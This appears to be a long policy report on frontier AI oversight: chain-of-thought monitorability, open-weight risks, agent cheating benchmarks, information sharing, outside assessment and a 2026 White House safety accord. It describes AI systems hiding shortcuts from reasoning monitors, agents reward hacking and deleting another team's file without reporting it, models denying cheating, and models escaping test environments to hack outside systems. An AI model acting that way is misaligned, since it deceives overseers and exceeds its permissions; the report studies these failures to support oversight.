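In July 2025, researchers from rival laboratories published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), a joint paper on keeping this reasoning readable. It called for more research and for investment in monitoring alongside other safety methods, and recommended that frontier developers consider how their design and training decisions affect monitoring. Its endorsers included Samuel Bowman of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The paper gives its authors' own views and does not commit their employers.

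Six months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended four norms that each leave developers considerable freedom.

| What the brief recommends | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|
| Create and publish tests of how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, and report the results | Results go in model cards "as appropriate", once standard tests exist |
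| Avoid training the reasoning to "look nice" | Applies only if all else is equal |
| Prefer designs that must write out long reasoning | Applies only if all else is equal, and until other methods give similar insight |
| Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when designing models | No minimum score, and no rule for how much capability to give up |

The advice against making reasoning look nice is meant to keep models from learning to hide bad behaviour. If a developer penalises the coding agent for writing that it will edit the tests, the agent may learn to edit them without saying so. The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend publishing internal reasoning, because a company that expects the public to read it may be tempted to clean it up. This concern is reasonable, but if the reasoning is not published, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of what it contains.

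The design preference concerns "latent" reasoning, in which a model works through a long problem in internal numbers instead of writing out its steps. This might make a model faster or more capable, but it would leave monitors with little or nothing to read.

The brief gives the example of a developer that sensibly rejects a change because it would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. The choice is more difficult when a change would greatly increase capability and only slightly reduce readability, particularly if a competitor is likely to make the same trade-off. The brief does not resolve this case, and it says that other considerations may override its recommendations. One is process supervision, which rewards good individual steps of reasoning. This may make models safer, but it requires developers to train the reasoning text that monitors rely on.

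### Google's training accident and other evidence

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described an accidental breach of the norm. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the model's own admissions would therefore have missed a larger share of shortcuts after the accident and overstated the improvement.

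This was one run at one company, but it fits earlier research. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk by a lead author of the joint paper, cites work at OpenAI in which rewarding a model for satisfying a reasoning monitor made the monitor less useful. The accident also shows that, to follow the norm, developers who agree with it still have to check which parts of a model's output their penalties affect.

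Reasoning may become less readable even without such a mistake. According to the same talk, long reinforcement learning can make a model's written thoughts drift away from ordinary English, and models already use some words in peculiar ways.

OpenAI has published more encouraging results. Models were surprisingly bad at controlling how they wrote their reasoning when asked to, which suggests that they might also struggle to hide their intentions from a monitor. Larger models had somewhat more control, but more post-training and longer reasoning reduced it.

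More recent tests suggest the opposite. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before release, has tracked their monitorability. *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (AI Security Institute, 2026) defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that support monitoring were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. These results deserve more weight than OpenAI's because they cover newer models and more than one property.

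Developers could make the trend easier to follow by publishing comparable figures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects the model's decisions, how often monitors detect problems, and how much it helps monitors to read the reasoning. In the paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company disclosed all four.

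### What changes when anyone can download the model

Most of the safeguards above are separate from the model and run on the developer's servers. When a company releases open weights, users receive the model without those safeguards.

| | Developer hosts the model | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Users can try jailbreaks | Users can also train the refusals away |
| Filters | The developer can check every conversation | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |
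| Access and monitoring | The developer can suspend an account | The developer may not know who the users are |
| Repairs | The developer can replace a faulty version for everyone | Old copies remain in use |
| Reading the reasoning | The developer decides who sees it | Whoever runs the model can read it |

The Frontier Model Forum cites research in which fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful questions and answers was sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training and remove its refusals. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can inspect their training data first, but it can't inspect the data people use to fine-tune open weights on their own computers.

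Members of the Frontier Model Forum have released both open-weight and closed models. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, along with safety tools that other companies can use. Llama Guard classifies harmful text, and AlignmentCheck checks an agent's reasoning for signs that a prompt injection has changed its goal. These tools help a bank that wants to run a model safely, but they can't prevent misuse by someone who runs the model without them.

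Amazon, also a member, released Ergo, a model with downloadable weights, on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Amazon presents it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. A Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

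The European developer Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones.

*Frontier Mitigations* notes that companies releasing open weights may have different practices from those that host their models, and lists safeguards for open releases among the areas that need more work. No title on the Forum's publication list up to July 2026 is specifically about open weights. The Forum's members therefore share a description of safeguards but have no published common rule for when a model is too dangerous to release with open weights.

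### The dispute over open weights

Open weights have several advantages. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. A small company can adapt a model cheaply and keep using it even if the developer raises prices or goes out of business. Researchers can study activations and complete chains of thought that companies often keep private. OpenAI compared its models with DeepSeek and Kimi models in its monitoring study, partly because the full reasoning of those models was available.

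The main argument against open weights is that a release can't be undone. If a hosted chatbot turns out to help people make weapons, its developer can add a filter the same day. The developer of an open model with the same ability can publish a safer version, but anyone who has a copy of the dangerous one can keep using it.

The argument about rivals' releases also applies to open models. Releasing one more adds little danger if people can already download an equally dangerous one, but the argument can't justify releasing the first model with that level of danger.

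Another possible reply is that open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. A software company can use a strong hosted model to find and fix flaws in its products before attackers have an open model that can find them. But in biology, a few months is very little time to develop a vaccine or improve screening of DNA orders. The delay is therefore a much better argument for releasing a model with hacking skills than for releasing one that makes biological weapons easier to produce.

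The benefits of open release probably outweigh these risks for models below the danger thresholds. If a model exceeds any of the thresholds, the case for releasing it openly depends largely on whether developers can build safeguards into its weights that users can't remove.

### Safeguards inside the weights

The most direct method is to filter detailed material about weapons out of the training data. This avoids a weakness of refusal training, which is meant to suppress information the model has already learned. But much of the relevant biology is also necessary for medicine, and a model may infer a dangerous procedure from harmless facts. A user can also paste the missing documents into a conversation or train the model on them.

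"Unlearning" is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model after training. It is cheaper than training a new model, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may be able to restore the knowledge by training the model on a small set of examples. Developers can also use a large model to train a narrower one that can, for example, diagnose illnesses but lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons. The narrow model might still recover the missing ability, and developers would need to build and maintain a separate model for each purpose.

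In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described unlearning and narrow models as exploratory and said developers relied more heavily on safeguards applied after deployment. Open-weight developers can't enforce most of these safeguards, but they can test a planned release by trying to train the dangerous ability back in, as an attacker would. If a small team can do this in a week, the developer should assess the model as though the ability had never been removed.

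### How often agents cheat

Developers broadly agree that agents shouldn't cheat, but their models behave very differently. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking, or getting credit for a task without properly doing it. The test gives agents ordinary jobs that they can complete by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

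Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios.

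| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences mean little. An agent that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would score:

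(1 ÷ 5) ÷ 25 = 0.008, or 0.8%

One more lapse would double that. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and the top of that range is almost as high as Gemini 4 Neon's score. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

Company policy doesn't explain the differences in scores either, since Google's two models are almost 55 points apart. Open weights may partly explain the middling scores, but the two worst models are closed. The differences probably depend more on how developers trained each model.

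The scores also depend on the tasks. Gray Swan chose situations in which cheating was possible, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 62.8% is not necessarily how often it would cheat in everyday jobs. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder ones. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks in July 2026 cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

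Companies that deploy agents can reduce cheating without changing the model. Thaman closed off shortcuts in the test environments with some simple changes, and cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to about 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on more benchmarks. It has a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes its data. A buyer would need to look at more than the cheating scores, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheated less than Google's, but Google's were among the best at resisting hostile instructions in outside content.

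## What developers tell each other and what outsiders may check

Gray Swan can measure how often released models cheat, but outsiders know much less about what happens inside the companies. A developer may fix a new jailbreak without telling anyone, or have an unreleased model that misbehaves when staff use it. Rivals, governments and the public usually learn of such problems only if the developer tells them or lets an outside assessor in.

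### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary agreement that lets them share information about some safety and security problems. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories. Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons.

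Only members receive the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows them to use it only for nine purposes, all related to safety and security. For example, a company that learns of a flaw in a rival's model can test its own model for the same flaw or train its filters to catch it.

These restrictions matter because competition law limits what rivals can tell each other. If two companies exchanged their prices or release plans, they could use the information to avoid competing. A warning about a dangerous ability can raise a similar concern, since it may also reveal how advanced an unreleased model is. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. But more than a year after the signing, Meserole told Congress that companies needed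 clear guidance on what they could share under competition and export control law. He also wanted the government to clarify when it might have to publish information that companies volunteer.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update from the Frontier Model Forum, reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" across the member firms.

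The Forum did not say how many reports there were or give an example of an improvement. One company may have supplied nearly everything, or all six may have contributed equally. The updates are good evidence that the channel is in use, but not that it has made models much safer.

### How news of a jailbreak spreads

Before the agreement, Anthropic published several jailbreaks and the Forum alerted researchers at other member firms. That was fairly simple, because anyone could already read about them. The agreement matters more for a jailbreak that nobody has published. Suppose an outside tester finds a way to make one member's chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent:

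1. The tester tells the developer, which reproduces the jailbreak and starts changing its filters.
2. The developer decides whether to share it. The agreement allows this but is voluntary.
3. If the developer shares it, the other five members receive the details in confidence and try the jailbreak on their own models.
4. Any member whose model gives dangerous answers can adjust its safeguards and add the jailbreak to its regular tests.

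Everyone else has to find out in other ways.

| Who | How they might learn of the jailbreak | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers outside the Forum | Through a pilot that the Forum planned in February 2026 | In May the Forum was still working to include them |
| The US government | From the developer, through a separate voluntary channel, or in a compulsory report if the jailbreak leads to a serious incident | The developer may say nothing, and the jailbreak may not meet the definition of an incident |
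| Small developers and the public | When someone publishes it | The agreement doesn't provide for publication |

Meserole says many frontier developers have their own channels to the US government, including to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Forum wants to build shared channels with governments, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how.

Keeping a new jailbreak secret at first makes sense because publishing it would help attackers before developers could respond. The case for secrecy is weaker once the large companies have fixed their models, since a small firm may be running an open-weight model with the same flaw and never hear about it.

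### Copying a model from its answers

Members also have a commercial reason to share information. They want to stop rivals from copying their models through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies often distill their own models, for instance to make a smaller version that runs on a phone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) covers people who covertly distill someone else's model, often in breach of its terms of use. How much they can copy depends partly on how many answers they collect and how much computing power they have.

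A model's reasoning is especially valuable to someone trying to copy the model, since it shows how the model solves a problem. Companies usually hide the full chain of thought, but a copier can try to get at it indirectly. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways: asking the model to show its reasoning on a hard science question, improve a draft chain of reasoning, or grade an answer and explain the grade. A copier can also collect ordinary answers to carefully chosen prompts. A more elaborate method trains another program to tell the copy's answers from the original's, then adjusts the copy until the program can't distinguish them.

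Copiers target a model's abilities in science, coding, general reasoning and tool use. They also target its multimodal skills, for example by submitting photographs or diagrams, asking the model to label them, and training the student model on the labels.

Every one of these requests could be innocent. A chemistry teacher might upload a diagram and ask for labels, or ask the model to grade an essay. The amount of use may not reveal much either. Suppose a copier wants a million answers and spreads the work over 10,000 accounts:

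1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 answers per account

An ordinary customer could easily ask that many questions in a month. But if the copier uses several companies' models, those companies may be able to link the accounts by comparing payment details or network addresses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information through the Forum to detect copying by Chinese competitors, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

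On safety, the Forum argues that a student model can acquire a teacher model's abilities but not its safeguards. A copied coding model might be good at finding software flaws but have little training in refusing requests to exploit them. Meserole adds that if whoever made the copy releases it openly, anyone can misuse it.

This argument is strong for dangerous abilities but much weaker for a student model that has only learned to write better essays. In that case the companies are mainly protecting their income. US authorities estimate that American laboratories lose billions of dollars a year in revenue to such copying, The Decoder reports. Sharing account data to catch a copier therefore serves both safety and business, which makes it harder to say what competition law should allow. Meserole told Congress that guidance on this would be "especially valuable".

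Fear of copying gives companies another reason to hide their models' reasoning. When they do, outside researchers need special access to check it for signs of deception.

### When an authorised agent causes harm

Companies also have to decide which failures to report to the authorities. Existing US definitions of a security incident fit agents badly, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its filing to NIST. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to delete all of the past month's emails and all messages from a certain person. The user wants to delete only that person's messages from the last month, but the agent deletes everything in both groups. Suppose the inbox has 600 messages from the last month and 200 from that person, with 15 in both groups. The agent deletes:

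600 + 200 − 15 = 785 messages

The user wanted to lose 15. Nobody attacked the agent, it had permission to delete mail, and the request can be read either way.

Anthropic gives two more examples. An agent without email access passes on a message by writing it in the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent can't open the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budgets, job offers and public information.

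Anthropic points out that the standard definition, from a federal law on information security, centres on events that occur "without lawful authority" and endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The agents in these examples arguably had authority, since their users had granted the access they used. It is less clear whether they met the second condition. Losing 770 wanted emails surely affects their availability, but the salary agent read only documents it had permission to read.

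NIST's incident response guidance has the same gap. All seven of its examples begin with "an attacker", and its detection advice focuses on signs such as stolen passwords and unusual network traffic. A security team that looked only for these signs could miss an agent that uses its own valid password to do the wrong thing. Microsoft raised the same objection, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

Organisations were also deploying AI systems faster than they were updating their plans for handling incidents, according to a talk abstract by Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services for a workshop in May, published by NIST (2026).

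### What to report, and to whom

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. The last column shows how each applies to the deleted emails.

| Activity | When and between whom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, among companies, researchers and governments | The developer warns others that agents misread this kind of request |
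| Incident reporting | After a defined event, usually from a company to an authority | The company files a report if the loss is serious enough |
| Incident response | Immediately, by the company and any outside help | Staff stop the agent and restore the emails from a backup |

The Forum wants incident reporting to be narrow. It argues that if the definition of an incident is too broad, authorities will receive so many reports that they miss the important ones. If the definition is vague, companies will interpret it differently and their figures won't be comparable. The Forum also wants deadlines that leave enough time to investigate, and authorities with staff who can act on the reports. It warns that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

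Its members would be among the companies that have to report, so they have an interest in a narrow definition of what must be reported. The brief recommends that such companies help write the definition, and that near misses and minor incidents be reported voluntarily. This would keep the number of reports manageable, but a regulator might never discover that the same small mistake had happened at hundreds of companies. One compromise would be to require full reports of serious incidents and only regular totals of minor ones.

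The Forum's brief is also in some tension with Anthropic's filing. The Forum wants definitions specific enough that every company applies them the same way. Anthropic wants a shared vocabulary for agents' failures but doubts that any definition can settle in advance what counts as a failure, because that depends on what the user intended. Regulators could partly avoid this problem by defining incidents by their results, such as the amount of money lost.

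The Frontier Model Forum stated in its slides at the NIST workshop that it does not take part in compulsory reporting. Its own channel is for voluntary sharing.

A rival proposal would share information about AI vulnerabilities far more widely. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the defence company Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network, in their filings to NIST, called for a database of these vulnerabilities similar to CVE. CVE is a public list that gives each known software flaw its own number, so that a hospital, for example, can check whether its programs are affected. A similar list for AI would help the small firm with the open-weight model, which the Forum's agreement leaves out.

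A public list of flaws works best when users can install a fix. The developer of an ordinary program can often fix a flaw completely and publish the details afterwards. But a jailbreak may work only some of the time, affect several companies' models and be hard to fix completely, so a detailed entry could help attackers for years. The list could still be useful if it named the affected models and the kind of weakness but left out the exact prompt. Flaws in the software around an agent, such as a faulty permission check, are much more like ordinary software flaws and would fit such a list well.

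### What an outside assessor can check

Sharing and reporting depend on developers' own accounts, but in a third-party assessment someone other than the developer examines the model or the developer's evidence. The August 2025 report on these assessments, part of the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* series, lists three purposes for them: confirming the developer's work, testing its claims with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks.

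| Purpose | What the assessor does | What access the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Repeats the developer's tests | A nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules |
| Confirmation | Reviews how the developer designed its tests | Test designs, scoring rules and statistical methods |
| Confirmation | Reviews the whole argument that the model is safe | Risk analysis, test results and the rules for decisions |
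| Different methods | Runs tests of its own | A representative model, perhaps also one with limited safety training |
| Different methods | Tries to defeat the safeguards | A model with its safeguards on, and a list of known weaknesses |
| Extra expertise | Helps the developer design or run tests | Depends on the job |

Suppose a developer reports that its new model falls just short of a biological threshold. An assessor who repeats the tests may find a scoring mistake that, once corrected, puts the model over the threshold. But if the questions cover only textbook biology, even a perfect repetition will produce the same uninformative score. A reviewer of the test design could notice that the questions omit the practical steps where attackers usually fail, but wouldn't see the scoring mistake, because it appears only when someone runs the test.

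A review of the whole argument relies on documents that describe how the safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work under attack. Trying to defeat the safeguards can reveal the difference, though the result depends on the tester's skill. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, and that a model near one might also need tests that use different methods.

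METR has done several of these jobs at Anthropic. In March 2026 it published a review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own tests had presumably missed them, which is a good reason to let outsiders test such systems.

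### Who chooses and pays the assessor

In the practices the Forum describes, the developer engages the assessor and decides the timing and depth of the work. The assessor should receive only the minimum information necessary, and the developer can protect secrets such as training data and the model's weights. The Forum doesn't settle who should pay, and it lists "sustainable funding models" among the subjects that need more work.

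Developers need some control over who assesses their models and how much access assessors get, because an assessor with poor security could leak a dangerous model and few organisations have the right skills. But a developer can also use that control to choose an assessor that is unlikely to embarrass it, or to give a critical one less access next time. Even an honest assessor has a reason to avoid unnecessary conflict if it depends on the developer for access.

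*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) found that, apart from a few limited trials, assessors mostly had the same access as the public and depended on companies' goodwill. It argues that auditors should have access comparable to that of trusted engineers inside the company, and that their findings should not put their access or finances at risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside evaluators often get too little information and time, which makes their results less reliable.

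The European Union's code for general-purpose AI requires independent assessors under certain conditions, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The code also calls for "appropriate access" but doesn't specify what that means in practice, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They propose a common way to describe levels of access, so that a developer and an assessor can at least agree on what the developer is offering. In the United States, several companies have given evaluators access before release, but Apollo Research (2026), itself an evaluator, noted in May that they did so voluntarily.

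Researchers who have no arrangement with a developer also risk losing their accounts, because the developer's monitoring system may not distinguish jailbreak testing from an attack. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models may also face legal threats. It cites calls for a "safe harbour" to protect people who test models in good faith. Such a rule would need a way to identify good-faith testers, since an attacker could also claim to be a researcher.

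### What METR was allowed to see

The most extensive recent example of outside access is a trial that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed whether agents that the companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited chains of thought. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally.

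METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that wide access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. This supports the evaluators' argument that better access produces more useful conclusions.

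Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval. In this trial, the companies couldn't veto the public report, but they could withhold any of their own non-public information from it. METR told readers about such cuts only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the trial silently before approving any of its information for the report. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after METR found something alarming.

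METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The result is good evidence about internal agents as a group but weak evidence about which company has the biggest problem.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs the companies' permission to see unreleased models. The same page lists fifteen evaluations of particular models since 2023. Twelve were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic on their own models. The other three covered open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could evaluate without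 the developers' help.

METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026. It now wants regular assessments of whole companies, because a review tied to a product launch can miss dangerous models that employees have been using for months.

Independent assessors can't always publish everything they find. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed three tiers for the results of biological tests: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. A list of the exact laboratory problems a model can solve might help an attacker. That is a good reason to withhold the list, but not to withhold whether an outsider tested the model or whether the model crossed a threshold.

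### What the companies behind 30 agents disclose

Most companies that sell agents publish much less than this. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents. From 95 candidates, they kept agents that could carry out general tasks with little supervision, were publicly available and needed no programming skill to set up. Each agent also needed either wide public interest, measured by web searches or by stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI safety agreements or transparency rankings. The final list contained 12 chat-based agents, 5 that operate a browser or device, and 13 that automate work in companies.

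Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using documents and websites up to the end of 2025. At least one other researcher checked each entry. The researchers then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They didn't test the agents, so the index measures disclosure and can't show which agent is safest.

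| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A scheme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| Use of a sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety. Across the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

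A company with a missing entry may have run the test but kept the results private or shared them only with customers. The search could also have missed documents written in Chinese, so two native Chinese speakers reviewed the search for safety policies. They found a policy for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China. Even if a company has tested its agent, a buyer who can't see any results has little basis for deciding how much authority to give it.

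Publishing tests of the underlying model doesn't fill the gap. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run on OpenAI's models and work with a company's customer records. OpenAI can test whether its model follows hostile instructions, but it can't know which records a particular business will let the agent change. HubSpot says a security firm tried to break into Breeze, but it published neither the method nor the results.

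## Signed pledges, enforcement and the pace of development

Assessors in the United States have mostly depended on a company's goodwill to examine its unreleased models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The six companies promised to let independent auditors check their safety controls, and the accord also calls for internal checks and oversight by each company's board.

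Trump published the accord as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Its signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", as webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports. The document has one page of text and one of signatures.

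"Superintelligence" here means AI in general, though the term usually means AI far more capable than people. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### Four layers of checks

The accord asks each company to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
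2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

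*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists several incidents that preceded the line about hacking. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. These incidents happened during testing, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have come too late.

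The structure resembles the way a large company checks its accounts. Staff keep the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits them, and a committee of directors receives the results. But financial auditors follow common accounting rules, and companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish their audited accounts. AI auditors have no comparable rules, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish anything.

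Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, have not signed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company on the day its chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at its developer conference.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any way to enforce it. The accord wouldn't give anyone the power to fine a signatory that cancelled its outside audit, or to block that company's next model.

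Trump expects other pressures to make the companies keep their pledges. He told reporters that "their companies are at stake" if something goes wrong, and that the companies will be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The threat to their business works only if customers learn about a failure and can easily switch to another company. The companies also have limited ability to police each other, because rivals can rarely see inside each other's laboratories and members of the Frontier Model Forum share warnings only voluntarily.

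A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor had checked its models, the FTC would have a fairly clear case. It would be harder to show that a company's controls weren't "robust", since the accord doesn't define the word. Duball points out that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse, but not the FTC.

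California's law on safety frameworks could also make part of the accord enforceable. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote the four layers into its framework would have a legal duty to carry them out.

Private lawsuits may have more effect than the accord. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face, in which the plaintiffs argue that the model's autonomy doesn't excuse the company. Anthropic told prospective investors that its products could expose it to "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

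### Which promises anyone could check

The promises differ in how easy they would be to check, even if a company were willing to answer questions about them.

| Promise | What an outsider could confirm | What would remain hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor capabilities and alignment | The company runs tests and has a written policy | Whether the controls are "robust" |
| Prevent models from hacking | A break-in that the company or victim reports | Whether there were break-ins that nobody noticed |
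| Have an internal team check the controls | The team exists and has a named leader | Whether executives act on its warnings |
| Use an independent auditor | The auditor's name and the date of the work | Whether the auditor saw enough, and felt free to criticise |
| Create an independent board committee | The members and their ties to the company | Whether the committee demands changes |
| Meet regularly to update standards | The dates and any published standards | Whether the standards change what companies do |

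The easiest promises to check are those to have something in place, such as a team, an auditor or a committee. Checking whether these make the models safer is much harder. Suppose an auditor plants 100 examples of bad behaviour and a company's monitoring system misses 30. The company has kept its promise to use an auditor. It must then fix the problem, but the accord sets no standard for how good the system has to become, so one company might stop when its system misses only five examples and another when its system misses 25.

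The accord also needs to define "independent". Stock exchanges have rules on which directors count as independent of a listed company, but the accord doesn't specify whether those rules apply. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes and can decide who sits on the board, so a director with no business ties to Meta could still owe the seat to him.

Events at OpenAI show why an internal team may not be enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI saw the danger but couldn't get executives to act. The accord tries to address this by having such teams also report to the board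 committee. That should make warnings harder to ignore, though the committee would probably need to hear them before the model's next test rather than at a quarterly meeting.

### Criticism and defence of the accord

Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told NPR that reducing the harm from AI will take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Pascal's argument is that the companies make the unsafe decisions while the public bears the costs. A pledge doesn't change that incentive. Suppose a company can earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month early, with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is:

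0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

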